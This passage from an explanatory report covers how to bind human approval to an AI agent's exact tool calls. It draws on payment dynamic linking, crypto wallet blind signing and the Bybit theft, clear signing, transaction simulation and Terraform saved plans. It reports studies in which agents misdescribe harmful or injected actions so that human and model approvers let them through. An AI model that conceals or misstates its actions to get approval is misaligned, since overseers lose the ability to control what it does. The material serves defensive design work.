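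The European Union has a similar rule for payments, called dynamic linking. When a customer authorises an electronic payment remotely, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) generally requires the bank to show them the amount and the payee and produce a code specific to both. The chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* makes the code invalid if either changes and requires the bank to protect the displayed information from tampering. The EU is revising its wider payment law, and Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the new texts still awaited the European Parliament's adoption in November 2026.

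Agents make the requirement harder to meet. Weng notes that an attacker may control the component that usually writes the description. Most people also need a shell command translated into plain language before they can judge it, whereas the meaning of a bank transfer is obvious.

### A $40 payment, step by step

Suppose Larkfield's agent wants to pay a $40 invoice from the hosting company. In a design built by Kodathala and colleagues, the agent would have to make the payment through a gateway, a program that runs on a separate computer and holds the payment credentials.

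1. The agent sends its call to the gateway, which reduces the call to a standard description. This lists the tool, the kind of effect, every argument and recipient, the user and session, and an expiry time. The gateway rejects any argument it doesn't recognise and leaves out the agent's explanation.
2. The gateway builds the approval screen from the standard description. The title names every recipient, each value has a fixed label, and characters that would normally be invisible appear as visible marks.
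3. The gateway computes a digest of the description, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the description changes. Two different descriptions with the same digest are practically impossible to find.
4. The manager reads the screen and approves. Her phone signs the digest, together with a number identifying this request, using a passkey (a login key that the phone holds and the agent can't reach).
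5. The gateway checks the signature and the expiry time, marks the approval as used, and runs the description it stored in the first step.

Now suppose that after the manager answers, the agent rebuilds the call, drops a decimal point, and sends the payment again. The digests in this table are invented for the example.

| | What the manager approved | What the agent sends later |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `pay_invoice` | `pay_invoice` |
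| Payee | The hosting company | The hosting company |
| Amount | 40.00 USD | 400.00 USD |
| Digest | `7c1e…93` | `b20f…5a` |

The gateway computes the digest of the new call and compares it with the signed one:

digest(call to run) = digest(call approved).

The manager signed a payment of $40, but the gateway has received one for $400, so it refuses the payment. Nobody has to notice the difference or decide whether it matters. The manager's signature is genuine, but it is valid only for $40. To pay $400, the agent would have to submit a new request, and the manager would see that amount on the screen.

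If the harness always runs its stored copy, the agent's later version can't affect the payment, and comparing digests is an additional check. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a business system that saves the call's name, parameters and risk assessment when it asks for approval, then resumes from that copy after the answer. The agent can do other tasks in the meantime. Using a stored copy suits approvals that take days, because an agent is more likely to rebuild a call differently after a long wait.

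The standard description must be the same for equivalent calls. If "40" and "40.00" produced different digests, the gateway would refuse a payment that the manager had approved. But a description that left out the currency would give $40 and €40 the same digest, so the designer needs to decide for each tool which differences are only formatting.

Making each approval valid for only one use prevents a second $40 payment when the agent retries after a network error. The gateway has to check that the approval is unused and mark it as used in one indivisible operation, or two simultaneous retries could both go through. The expiry time limits how long an unused approval stays valid, which matters if the invoice is cancelled or someone else pays it.

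In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, every scripted attempt to change or reuse an approved action succeeded when the approval named only a session or run, and all of them failed against the full design. The gateway's own processing took a few milliseconds per request, so most of the effort lies in building it and describing every tool in a fixed format.

The designer also has to define what counts as approval. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) distinguishes giving information from giving permission. A customer who tells an agent why they want to cancel an order has supplied a fact that the cancellation policy requires, but hasn't yet approved the cancellation. The software then displays the exact action and its consequences, and each confirmation covers only one execution of that action.

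An exact match isn't possible when a person approves limits in advance, so Kodathala and colleagues' gateway puts the limits in the signed description. A grant can leave an amount open up to a maximum, but it must specify the recipient, account or file path. AP2's signed purchase limits work similarly. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a signed record that shows whether an agent was acting within such limits or a person had approved the specific action. With that record, Larkfield's accountant could tell which payments the manager had seen.

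### When the same call has a different effect

Even when an approval is bound to a specific call, the call's effect can change before it runs. Larkfield's manager might approve an email to the staff mailing list, and a colleague might add an outside contractor to the list before the agent sends the email. The call and its digest are unchanged, but the email now reaches someone the manager didn't have in mind.

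*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* names this problem stale consent. It also arises when software repeats a search after approval, fills in a missing value, or follows a link whose target has changed. The proposed remedy is a dry run, which computes the action's effect without making lasting changes, so that the person approves it.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system that ties approval to the current state of the data. In one example, a customer wants to cancel the unshipped items in an order. Business rules select the items, calculate the refund, and specify that everything else in the order must remain unchanged. The approval applies to this result and can be used only once. If it covered only the instruction "cancel the unshipped items," the refund would depend on what had shipped by the time the agent acted.

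Terraform can similarly save a computed set of changes to run later. If a service offers no preview, as many don't, the harness can at least reread the relevant data just before acting, compare it with what the approver saw, and ask for approval again if it differs. At Larkfield, the harness would compare the members of the mailing list.

### Reading the real action in a browser

A call to a payment service includes the amount, but a browser agent's click on a button doesn't. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes software that ignores the button's label and reads the destination site, recipient and amount from the web form that the click would submit. It displays them in the browser's own interface, which the web page can't alter, and makes "Deny" the most prominent choice. When the browser sends the form's data, the software compares the recipient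 and amount with the approved values and cancels the action if either differs.

This design also helps in recognising the last click before a purchase. The software asks for approval when a click would submit a form that changes something, whatever the button is called.

Irshad and colleagues tested the system on 13 harmful scenarios and 11 legitimate ones, in 293 trials with five models. The harmful action succeeded in 78% of trials without an approval step and in 72% when the approval screen repeated the page's own label. With the new card, the harmful action never succeeded, and the agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks, compared with 80% without an approval step.

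These results depend heavily on the simulated approver, a fixed rule that refused every card marked as high-risk. The 0% therefore shows that the software detected each harmful action in the test, not that people would have refused it. The legitimate tasks also favoured the system. It marks a payment as high-risk if the user's instruction doesn't mention the amount, and the instruction for every legitimate task involving a payment mentioned it. If Larkfield's manager wrote only "pay the hosting invoice", the system would flag the correct $40 payment, and the simulated approver would refuse it.

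### Describing shell commands without the agent's help

Weng's software does the same job for shell commands. It decodes the command, reads any script the command runs if it can find the file, and lists the effects that matter for security. If it can't determine what the command does, it labels the command uninspectable and asks for approval.

This caution produces a great many prompts. Weng tested the software on 28,798 ordinary commands from a public collection, and it marked 87.0% of them uninspectable. On a separate catalogue of 1,330 ways to misuse common programs, it flagged 90.0% and let the rest through without a prompt. In about two thirds of the flagged cases, it could show the approver only that it had failed to interpret the command.

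Both error rates depend on a list of trusted programs. Adding programs to the list reduces the number of prompts, but every misuse that got through involved a trusted program. So trusted rendering of shell commands can bring back the constant prompts that make people stop reading. A sandbox would reduce the number of commands that need approval.

Weng's prototype doesn't implement everything that consent integrity requires. It assumes that the agent can't bypass the software or tamper with the approval screen, and Weng leaves enforcing this to future work. Weng also didn't test whether people understand the descriptions.

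### How much trusted rendering improves decisions

Kodathala and colleagues tested how trusted rendering affects 15 language models from 9 companies acting as automated approvers. Each model judged 23 harmful requests and 11 near misses (harmless requests that resemble harmful ones). The models saw either the agent's description of the action, a card built from the actual call with the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted, or the same card without the explanation.

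| What the model saw | Harmful requests refused | Harmless near misses refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| The trusted card, with the agent's explanation | 98% | 16% |

Individual models caught between 13% and 52% of the harmful requests when given the agent's description, and between 90% and 100% when given the card.

By design, many of the test's descriptions contained no sign of the problem. One harmful request had the same description as a harmless one, so no approver could have told them apart. The gap therefore measures how much an approver loses when the agent conceals or misstates what it is doing, but not how often agents do this. A designer whose agent usually describes its actions correctly would gain less from the card.

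The 16% refusal rate on harmless requests is mostly due to placeholders in the test material. To avoid using real content, the researchers had filled message bodies and uploads with text such as `<report placeholder>`. The card displayed this text, and the models reasonably objected to sending a placeholder instead of a report. They gave this reason for 88 of their 103 refusals of harmless requests, and without those 88 the rate would be about 2%. The placeholders don't explain the improvement on harmful requests. If every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss, the models would still have caught 92% of them.

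No people took part in any of these tests, and Kodathala and colleagues make no claim about how people would respond. People may not improve as much. Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command in 86% of sessions even though they saw its exact text. Unlike language models, tired approvers stop reading every line of a card.

The study also used simulated approvers, which are simple programs that follow fixed rules. The researchers took 609 cases from AgentDojo, a standard security test for agents, each pairing a task with an injected harmful action, and had the agent misdescribe the harmful action. An approver that compared the screen exactly with the task let through 54% of the harmful actions when the agent wrote the description and 3% when the screen showed the trusted card. Those 3% were actions that the gateway's rules allowed without asking. No person compares screens that thoroughly,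 so this is the most the card could achieve.

A different simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it appeared. Whether this approver saw the trusted card or the agent's own description, 54% of the harmful actions succeeded. Removing the explanation from the card reduced the figure to 5%. The 15 language models, by contrast, decided almost identically with and without the explanation. Nobody knows which of these approvers real people would resemble, so a cautious designer should leave the explanation out, or hide it behind a click and label it untrusted, as Kodathala and colleagues do by default.

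The simulations also suggest that the European payment rule requires screens to show too little for agents in general. When the simulated approver sometimes overlooked details, a screen with only the payee and the amount let through 20% of harmful actions, compared with 6% for the full card. An email can do harm through its recipients, text or attachments, which that screen would not show. Both percentages depend on how often the approver is assumed to overlook details, so they are useful only for comparing the two screens.

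### Whether approval needs a second device

In Kodathala and colleagues' experiments, asking for approval on a phone had no measurable benefit over showing the same trusted card on the agent's own computer. The results were identical in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and approver. The other three differed because only the phone version offered an "allow similar" option. This option helped an approver that read the card but sometimes missed details. But it raised the success rate of a harmful later action from 30% to 70% for an approver that often approved without reading, because one careless "yes" also covered that later action.

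The comparison couldn't have favoured the phone by much, because the experiments never tampered with the computer's display. A phone is useful if an attacker may control the whole computer and not only the agent. Its signature also lets an outsider confirm later which action was approved with the phone's key, without trusting Larkfield's records.

The signature doesn't prove what the person saw, because the phone's passkey signs the digest without displaying the action behind it. The approver relies on the web page to show the matching card. A mismatch between what was shown and what was signed contributed to the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. In their formal proof that only approved actions can run, Kodathala and colleagues assume that the page shows the card that matches the digest, that only the real user can register a passkey, and that the approver decides from the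 card and not from the agent's explanation. They found that the guarantee fails if any one assumption is dropped.

For a $40 invoice, a trusted prompt on the manager's own computer is probably enough, as long as the agent can't draw on it or click it. Larkfield might reserve the phone for large payments and for actions it may later have to justify to an auditor.

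## What cryptocurrency wallets learned about unreadable approvals

In a cryptocurrency wallet, each signature approves only one exact transaction. But people often can't read what they are signing, and some have lost a lot of money as a result. Wallet developers have tried several remedies, some of which would also work for agents.

### What a wallet signs

Ethereum is a public network that keeps a shared record of who owns what. It also runs programs, called smart contracts, that can hold money, exchange it or issue their own currencies, known as tokens. A wallet is an app or small device that keeps the user's secret key. When someone uses a website that works with Ethereum, the site prepares a transaction and the wallet displays it. If the user confirms, the wallet signs the transaction with the key and the network carries it out, after which nobody can reverse it.

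The approver needs to check three parts of a transaction: the destination, the amount of ether (Ethereum's own currency) and a block of encoded data. In a simple payment the data is empty, so the approver only needs to check the destination and the amount. If the destination is a contract, the data specifies which function to run and with what values, so it contains nearly everything the approver should check.

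Sigma Prime's *All Things Signatures* explains that the key signs a 32-byte digest of the transaction rather than the whole transaction, partly because a short digest is fast to sign however long the original is. A device that receives only the digest can show the user only 64 characters that nobody can interpret.

Blind signing means approving the encoded data, or only its digest, without being able to read it. *Clear Signing*, a page by the hardware wallet maker Ledger, warns that a user who signs blindly can't tell a legitimate transfer from a hostile one.

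### A token allowance in raw and readable form

Suppose Larkfield's manager wants to exchange 100 USDC, a token worth about a dollar, for ether. The exchange is a contract, and it can't take tokens from her wallet unless she has given it an allowance, which is permission to withdraw up to a set amount. Her wallet might show this request (the exchange's address is invented):

```
To:      the USDC contract
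Amount:  0 ETH
Data:    095ea7b3
         000000000000000000000000a1b2c3d4e5f60718293a4b5c6d7e8f9012345678
         0000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000005f5e100
```

The first eight characters of the data identify the function `approve`. The next line is the exchange's address, padded with zeros. The last line is the number 100,000,000 in base 16, which means 100 USDC because the contract counts in millionths of a USDC. In readable form, the request is "Allow Example Exchange to spend up to 100 USDC."

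The destination and the amount don't help here, because the destination is the token's own contract and the amount is zero. But people mostly check fields like these. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) surveyed 50 wallet users, of whom 78% said they check the token amount and 71% the recipient's address. About two thirds mainly trusted a familiar wallet or brand, while 32% relied on contract data they could verify.

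An unlimited allowance would differ only in the last line, which would be the letter `f` repeated 64 times. This is the largest number that fits in the field, 2<sup>256</sup> − 1, and it exceeds all the USDC in existence. Applications often request it so that users don't have to approve an allowance before every trade.

An unlimited allowance is a standing permission, like "always allow" for an agent's tool. It lasts until the manager sends a new transaction to cancel it. The exchange can withdraw tokens next year without another request, including tokens she hasn't received yet. If an attacker finds a flaw in the exchange's contract before she cancels, he may be able to take her entire balance.

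Qin and Duan also showed 30 people simulated screens from MetaMask, a popular wallet. Participants rated the unlimited allowance as much riskier than a limited one (4.3 versus 2.9 out of 5). But 12 would have signed the unlimited request and 13 the limited one, so recognising the risk hardly changed their decisions. Twelve would also have signed a phishing request.

### The Bybit theft

On or about 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in virtual assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, though some accounts put the amount at $1.4 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

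The money was in a cold wallet, which keeps its keys offline. According to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, at least three people had to sign each transaction. They reviewed what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the request they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet's contract. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. According to his account in CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, every signer saw the same false screen, which displayed the correct address.

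The signers were using a web page run by another company, Safe Wallet. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* quotes a report by the security firm Sygnia, which traced the malicious code to Safe Wallet's infrastructure and found no compromise of Bybit's own systems. Safe Wallet confirmed the findings. In a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency* (2025), Bybit said the attack "masked the signing interface".

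Requiring several signatures protects against one dishonest or careless person, but much less against a false screen that everyone relies on. Suppose each signer has a probability *m* of missing a bad transaction. If three signers make their mistakes independently,

chance that all three miss it = *m*<sup>3</sup>.

If *m* is 50%, the chance that three independent approvers all miss a dangerous request is 12.5%. But if all three judge the same convincing page, whatever fools one will probably fool the others, so the chance stays close to 50%. Even independent checks need attentive people, because three approvers who each miss dangerous requests as often as Anthropic's testers did would all miss one about 64% of the time.

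The web page showed the signers a readable but false account of the transaction. They also had a more trustworthy source, the display on the hardware device that held the key, but an expert interviewed for Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says that they approved the transaction without verifying its full details there. Bruikman (2026), in *Clear Signing*, an announcement by the Ethereum Foundation, explains that wallets often show accurate data in a form that people without technical expertise struggle to interpret, so the device's display was probably hard to read.

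Blind signing also contributed to the thefts of about $230 million from WazirX and $50 million from Radiant Capital, according to *Ethereum's Clear Signal* from Bankless.

### Typed data gives the fields names

Wallets also sign messages, for example to log in to a website or to authorise something another party will submit later. An early method let a website request a signature on any string of bytes. Qin and Duan explain that attackers could reuse such a signature elsewhere, and that wallets and applications should no longer use this method. A later method adds a fixed prefix that marks the text as an Ethereum message, but the text after the prefix can still mislead.

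*EIP712*, a standard in the Ethereum Improvement Proposals series, defines a way to sign structured data, in which each value has a name and a type, such as address or whole number. The message can also include the application and network it is meant for, so that a signature for one application doesn't work in another.

A user can grant a token allowance with such a message, called a permit. Larkfield's manager would see fields like these:

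| Field | Value on the screen | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `spender` | `0xa1b2…5678` | The exchange |
| `value` | `115792…639935` (78 digits) | No limit |
| `deadline` | `1798675200` | 31 December 2026 |

The names are easier to read than a block of characters, but the manager still has to know that the value is in millionths of a USDC and that the deadline counts seconds from 1970. Even a properly formatted date could mislead her, because in the usual kind of permit the deadline is for submitting the signature, and the resulting allowance continues after that date. The wallet users Qin and Duan surveyed rated expiry deadlines among the easiest parts of a request to understand.

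### Clear signing describes each contract's functions

Clear signing means showing the user what a transaction will do, in words and familiar units. Ledger (2026) dates its first version to 2023. *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) then proposed a common format for files called descriptors, which would let developers describe a contract once for every wallet.

Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *ERC-7730* sets out how a wallet uses it. For the manager's 100 USDC allowance, the steps would be:

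1. The wallet compares the transaction's destination and network with the contracts listed in the descriptor. If they don't match, it must not use the descriptor.
2. The descriptor contains the function's definition, including `approve(address,uint256)`. The wallet computes a digest of this text and compares the first four bytes with the start of the data, `095ea7b3`.
3. The wallet splits the remaining data into values and formats each one. It looks up the token's symbol and number of decimal places, which turns 100,000,000 into "100 USDC". If a trusted source has a name for the exchange's address, the wallet shows the name.
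4. The wallet displays the purpose of the call with the labelled values. It can also put them in a single sentence.

A descriptor can set a threshold above which the wallet shows "Unlimited" instead of an amount. An example in Ledger's documentation uses `0xFFFFFFFF`, which is about 4,295 USDC, so a wallet would show an allowance of 5,000 USDC as unlimited. Without any threshold, it would show an unlimited allowance as a number with more than 70 digits. Someone therefore has to choose a sensible threshold for each token.

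Under the standard, an application's own developers are meant to write its descriptor, because they know best how the contract works. But the developer of a malicious contract can also write a descriptor that makes it look safe. So Bruikman describes a system in which anyone can submit a descriptor to a public registry, independent reviewers publish statements that it is accurate, and each wallet decides which sources to trust.

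A correct descriptor can still produce a misleading sentence if an attacker controls one of the values. The standard gives the example of a token whose name includes the words "to vitalik.eth". The wallet might display "Send 100 USDT to vitalik.eth to 0x123…", and a hurried user would stop reading at the false recipient. The standard therefore recommends that wallets also show the fields separately or make them easy to open. They should display full addresses beside names and must warn about tokens they can't identify.

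In *EIP-7730*, a forum thread about the proposal, two of the standard's authors disagree about what should happen when a reviewer withdraws approval of a descriptor. One argues that the wallet should just stop using it. The other wants a separate state for descriptors removed as malicious, so that a wallet can distinguish a known danger from a contract nobody has described. The distinction matters to the approver because a missing description is common and easy to dismiss.

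Clear signing can also fail for part of a request. Some transactions, including those from shared wallets like Bybit's, contain a second call inside the first. If the wallet has no descriptor for the inner call, the standard lets it show a digest instead. The user would then see a readable description of the outer call but still sign the inner call, which is the important part, blind.

The Ethereum Foundation took over the registry in May 2026. According to Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation Launches Clear Signing Standard to End Blind Signing Exploits*, contributors include the wallet makers Ledger, Trezor and MetaMask. Coinspeaker's *Ethereum-Community beendet blindes Signieren* reported that Trezor planned to support the standard by 30 June.

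Users need both wallet support and a descriptor for each contract. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730*, written by a member of the working group, calls it "non-trivial" to extend the system to millions of contracts and dozens of wallets. Four Pillars, a research firm, notes that coverage depends on developers volunteering to write descriptors. Bruikman's announcement names many contributors but doesn't report what share of transactions wallets can now describe. The format is also still changing. Version 1 is obsolete, and version 3 is being drafted.

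Four Pillars also points out that clear signing would stop an attack like the one on Bybit only if the signers read the description on the hardware device's own screen. An attacker who had compromised the web page could also falsify a description shown there.

### How summaries and warnings changed decisions

Qin and Duan tested a similar idea with their own prototype, which added a plain-language summary to MetaMask's screen, highlighted important fields, and labelled each request as low, medium or high risk, with a short reason. One group used the prototype and another used a copy of the ordinary wallet, and each participant judged six simulated requests. The table shows how many people chose to sign each one.

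| Request | Experts' risk rating | Ordinary wallet | Summary and risk label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote on a proposal | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Exchange or move tokens | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Unlimited allowance | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

If the two high-risk requests count as harmful and the two low-risk ones as legitimate, the unsafe approval rate fell from about 35% to 14%, and the legitimate approval rate rose from about 60% to 89%. Fuller displays also reduced harmful approvals in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, but there they slightly reduced legitimate ones too. The results probably differ because the ordinary wallet's screen was so obscure that people refused many harmless requests.

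Both high-risk requests used typed data, so their fields had names. More than a third of the people with the ordinary wallet still signed an unlimited allowance, which suggests that naming the fields doesn't protect people well enough.

Risk labels may discourage people from approving transactions they want. In the medium-risk results, the share of people willing to exchange or move tokens fell by 22 percentage points. These requests have no clearly right answer, but people who exchange tokens usually want to. Several participants complained that they couldn't tell from a "medium" label what the risk was.

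The paper's numbers are inconsistent and call for some caution. Qin and Duan report 128 participants, 64 in each group, but the percentages in the table fit groups of 52 and 51, and several of their statistical tests are also based on about 103 people. They report that both groups were more than 85% accurate on low- and medium-risk requests, which doesn't match the table either. If the groups had 52 and 51 people, chance could explain the improvement on phishing, but the improvement on the unlimited allowance is much too large for that.

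How much time the prototype adds is also unclear. According to the paper's text, people using it took about seven seconds longer per request, but the average in the paper's table of times is only one second longer. They found the task easier with the prototype, rating its mental demand at 43 out of 100, compared with 68 for the ordinary wallet.

Because the prototype combined several changes, the experiment can't show how much the warning contributed. Participants mentioned the risk labels more often than anything else, and one called them "the first thing I look at". This attention to the labels would be a weakness if they were sometimes wrong, as the green ticks were in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. One participant said a wrong explanation would be worse than none. No real money was at stake, and each person saw only six requests, so the study doesn't show whether people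 would keep reading the warnings after months of use.

### How transaction simulation works

A description depends on someone having written it correctly. Simulation instead runs the transaction and reports what happened. Before the user signs, the wallet or a service working for it takes these steps:

1. It makes a working copy of the network's current state, including balances and the data that contracts have stored.
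2. It runs the transaction on the copy as if the user had signed it.
3. It compares the user's balances before and after.
4. It discards the copy and shows the difference, for example "You lose 100 USDC and receive 0.04 ETH."

Simulation is possible because Ethereum's state is public and every computer on the network must get the same result from the same starting point. It works even for contracts that nobody has described. If a malicious contract has a function named "claim reward" that takes the user's tokens, the simulation still shows the loss.

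The result can still be incomplete or wrong, as these examples with invented amounts show:

| Transaction | Simulated change in balances | What the user might not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Send 100 USDC to a supplier | −100 USDC | Whether the address belongs to the supplier |
| Exchange 100 USDC for ether | −100 USDC, +0.04 ETH | The price when the transaction actually runs |
| Allow an exchange to spend unlimited USDC | None, apart from the network fee | All later withdrawals |
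| Move 100 USDC to another network | −100 USDC | That 100 USDC will arrive on the other network |

A preview can be wrong because other people's transactions may run between the simulation and the real execution and change the price or the contract's data. Drawing on two years of simulating users' transactions, Persson (2024) gives two further causes in *Transaction simulation, the good, the bad & the ugly*. Some outcomes depend on randomness, and a contract can behave differently in a simulation than on the real network. An attacker could exploit that difference by writing a contract that looks harmless in the preview.

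Allowances are a more basic problem. Granting one moves no tokens, so a list of balance changes makes an unlimited allowance look harmless. Good wallet software can detect the new permission and list it separately, but no simulation can show what the other party will do with it later. Any withdrawal will be a separate transaction that doesn't need the user's approval.

The last row of the table comes from Ledger, which warns that a legitimate transfer between networks can look like a total loss in a simulation. Ledger promotes clear signing, so it has a reason to stress the weaknesses of simulation, but the point is sound because a simulation covers one network and the funds arrive on another. The two methods complement each other, since clear signing describes the transaction's purpose and simulation tests that description against the current state.

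### Enforcing the preview when the transaction runs

Exchanges already deal with changing prices by enforcing a limit. For example, the user agrees to trade 100 USDC for at least 0.039 ETH, and the contract cancels the trade if it would return less. The preview can then be slightly wrong without the user receiving less than they agreed to.

*EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending this protection to any transaction. A wallet could attach a check, called an assertion, that runs after everything else in the transaction. It would read the actual changes to balances, stored data and contracts' code, and compare them with the user's limits. If the check failed, the network would undo the transaction's effects. The user would still pay the fee, because otherwise attackers could make the network do large amounts of work for free.

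For the manager's exchange, the assertion could require that no more than 100 USDC leave her wallet, that at least 0.039 ETH arrive, and that no new allowance remain. A contract that met these conditions in the simulation but violated them on the real network would get nothing from her wallet.

Users can't rely on assertions yet, because the proposal is still a draft and depends on another proposed change to Ethereum. In October 2026, the Ethereum Foundation was exploring assertions as a next step alongside clear signing. An assertion would cover only the transaction it is attached to, so if the manager knowingly grants an unlimited allowance, it can't limit the withdrawals that follow. Software also has to choose the limits, and an attacker who controls that software could choose useless ones.

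### Which remedies would work for agents

Each value in a tool call normally has a name, which is the advantage that typed data gave wallets. Larkfield's harness can therefore show `delete_record` and `mail` without decoding anything. The wallet study suggests that showing these names isn't enough for most people.

Descriptors would transfer well because they don't need any shared state. A DNS provider could publish a file describing each of its tools, and every harness could use it to turn `records/8841` into "Delete the record mail.larkfield.example". Outside reviewers could vouch for the file, and Larkfield could choose which reviewers to trust. Harnesses should also copy the rule about values an attacker could have chosen. A file name or an email subject may come from an agent or a planted instruction, so the screen should show it in its own labelled field and never only inside a sentence.

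Keeping descriptions accurate would be harder for agent tools than for wallets. Anyone can see when a smart contract's code changes, but an online service can change what a tool does without telling its users. Each description should name the version of the tool it covers, and the harness should stop using the description when that version changes. A description also explains only the values in the call, so the harness would still need a separate lookup to warn that incoming mail will stop.

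Simulation works only where the harness can copy the state that an action would change, such as project files or a test database. The registrar, the DNS provider and the mail company keep their data on their own systems, so only they can offer a full preview. If the harness works out the new list of DNS records itself, it can't account for rules the provider applies internally. Simulating an email would show only that it had been sent.

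Larkfield can still ask a service to enforce limits when a call runs, as an exchange does with a minimum price. For example, the company card could decline any payment to the registrar above $30. Some services can also make a change only if the record still matches what the approver saw. But Larkfield can't undo everything together. Ethereum can cancel all of a transaction's effects, whereas the registrar won't refund the renewal if a later DNS change fails.

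Token allowances also suggest how to display standing grants. The screen should use the word "unlimited" if a grant has no limit, and a preview that reports "no changes" should still list any new permission.

If Larkfield requires two people to approve a large payment, the second should check it against a source that neither the agent nor the first approver's screen can affect. If both people looked at the same dashboard, they would repeat the arrangement that failed at Bybit. The second approver could instead get the payee's details from the original contract, for instance, and the amount from the bank's own app.

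## Using infrastructure change management as a template

Companies that run large computer systems had to control changes to them long before agents existed, a practice engineers call change management. It combines approval with previews, tests and ways to undo a change, and a designer can borrow most of it for agents. But it assumes that each change comes from a person who works at human speed and can answer questions about it.

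### Three classes of change

Many organisations follow ITIL, a widely used set of guidelines for running IT services. According to IT Process Maps' *Change Management*, ITIL counts any addition, modification or removal that could affect a service as a change. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university guide, describes three classes:

- A standard change is low-risk and routine, and follows a documented procedure. The organisation assesses the procedure once and authorises all later uses in advance.
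- A normal change gets its own assessment, in proportion to its risk, and a decision from a designated change authority. For a high-impact change, a change advisory board (CAB) may give advice. For others, ITIL encourages a colleague's review or automated tests, which are faster.
- An emergency change has to happen as soon as possible, for example to end a major outage.

A standard change resembles a standing rule for an agent but is much narrower. Atlassian, which sells change management software, gives the example of replacing a failing router with an identical working one. The approval applies only if the old router is failing and the new one is identical, whereas "always allow" in a coding agent covers every use of a tool. Larkfield could define a standard change as "point an existing web record at a server that has just responded to a test", and the harness could check both conditions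 before each update.

The rule for declaring an emergency should be stricter for agents than for staff. An agent stuck on a task may describe the obstacle as urgent, so only a person should be able to declare an emergency.

For a normal change, somebody fills in a change record. ITU Online's *Change Management ITIL* lists what will change, why, who asked for it and what outcome they expect. The reviewers then assess the risk, the dependencies and how ready the team is to roll the change back. Larkfield's record for deleting the mail record might look like this, with a test added:

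| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Delete the DNS record `mail.larkfield.example` |
| Purpose | Remove a record that points to the old server |
| Requested by | Nobody; the agent proposed it |
| Dependencies | The DNS entry that directs incoming mail to this name |
| Risk | Incoming mail stops |
| Test | Send a message from an outside account after the change |
| Rollback | Create the record again from a saved copy |

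The third and fourth rows would make most approvers stop. An agent that believes the record is a leftover would probably write "none" under dependencies, so the harness should fill in those two rows itself, using the stored instruction and the current DNS records.

### What Terraform shows before a change

Terraform, a tool made by HashiCorp, lets engineers describe the servers, databases and networks they want in text files. It keeps a record, called the state, of what it has built. The `terraform plan` command works out which changes would make the real systems match the files. HashiCorp says the command previews these changes without making them.

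Suppose Larkfield asks an agent to encrypt the database that holds its customers' orders and to correct a label on its web server. The agent edits two lines in the files. An invented and simplified preview might look like this:

```
  ~ server "web" will be updated in-place
      ~ label     = "test" -> "shop"

-/+ database "orders" must be replaced
      ~ encrypted = false -> true      # forces replacement
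      ~ address   = "10.0.4.17" -> (known after apply)

Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The `~` beside the server means that Terraform will change it without replacing it. The `-/+` beside the database means that Terraform will destroy it and create a new, empty one, because this hosting company can encrypt a database only when creating it.

A reviewer who saw only a diff of the agent's edit would see `false` become `true` on the encryption line, which looks like an improvement. Terraform's preview shows what the edit would destroy. An engineer would probably understand the preview, but Larkfield's manager would need a consequence statement such as "This will delete all current orders." The preview doesn't count the orders or check for a recent backup, so the harness would have to do both.

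### Applying exactly what someone approved

The `terraform apply` command carries out the changes. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, running it without a saved plan makes Terraform create a new plan and prompt for approval before carrying it out. The `-auto-approve` option skips this prompt. An agent that can run the command with this option can therefore carry out its own plan without human approval.

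A saved plan gives the designer more control. The agent runs `terraform plan` and saves the result to a file, a person approves the contents, and the harness passes that file to `terraform apply`. Terraform then makes only the changes in the file, which are the ones the person approved. It doesn't ask for confirmation when applying a saved plan, so the designer has to build the approval step between the two commands and keep the credentials for `terraform apply` away from the agent.

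Somebody else may change the systems while the plan is waiting. *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, explains how Terraform detects this. Each version of the state has a lineage, which is an identifier shared by every version in a series, and a serial, which is a number that rises with each new version. The plan file contains both. If the agent saved its plan at serial 41 and a colleague then applied another change, the serial would rise to 42 and Terraform would reject the plan as stale. The agent would need to make a new plan, and Larkfield would have to approve it.

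HashiCorp's hosted service, HCP Terraform, discards stale plans and may discard plans that nobody confirms within a few weeks. It never applies a saved plan without confirmation, even in projects that otherwise apply changes automatically.

The serial rises only when Terraform's own record changes, so if a colleague edits the database on the hosting company's website, the serial stays at 41 and Terraform still accepts the old plan. phoenixNAP's *terraform plan Command* notes that applying a saved plan skips checking live systems. For a risky change, the harness should make a second plan just before applying the first and stop if the two differ.

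Some values, such as the new database's address, don't exist until Terraform makes the change, so the preview marks them "(known after apply)". An approver can't judge these values, and the harness can check them only afterwards. Changes shown in the preview can also fail. If the third of five changes fails, Terraform leaves the first two in place, and someone has to decide whether to complete the remaining changes or undo the first two.

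### Stopping the replacement automatically

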